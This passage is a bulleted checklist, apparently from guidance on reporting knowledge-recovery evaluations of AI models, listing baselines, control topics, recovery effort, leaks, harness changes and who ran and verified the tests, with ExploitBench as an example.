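- The floor in each format, from a never-trained model where one exists and otherwise with the reasons for the estimate.
- Results in the same formats for a closely related topic and an unrelated one.
- The effort spent on recovery: prompts tried, tokens, training steps, access to internal states, and how much information the test itself could have added.
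- All leaks, including those that turned up after the planned budget ran out.
- Any change to the harness or the scorer since earlier results, with the older models tested again under the new settings.
- Who ran the tests and who checked them. For ExploitBench, a public test of exploit writing, Anthropic ran its own models and then gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them.
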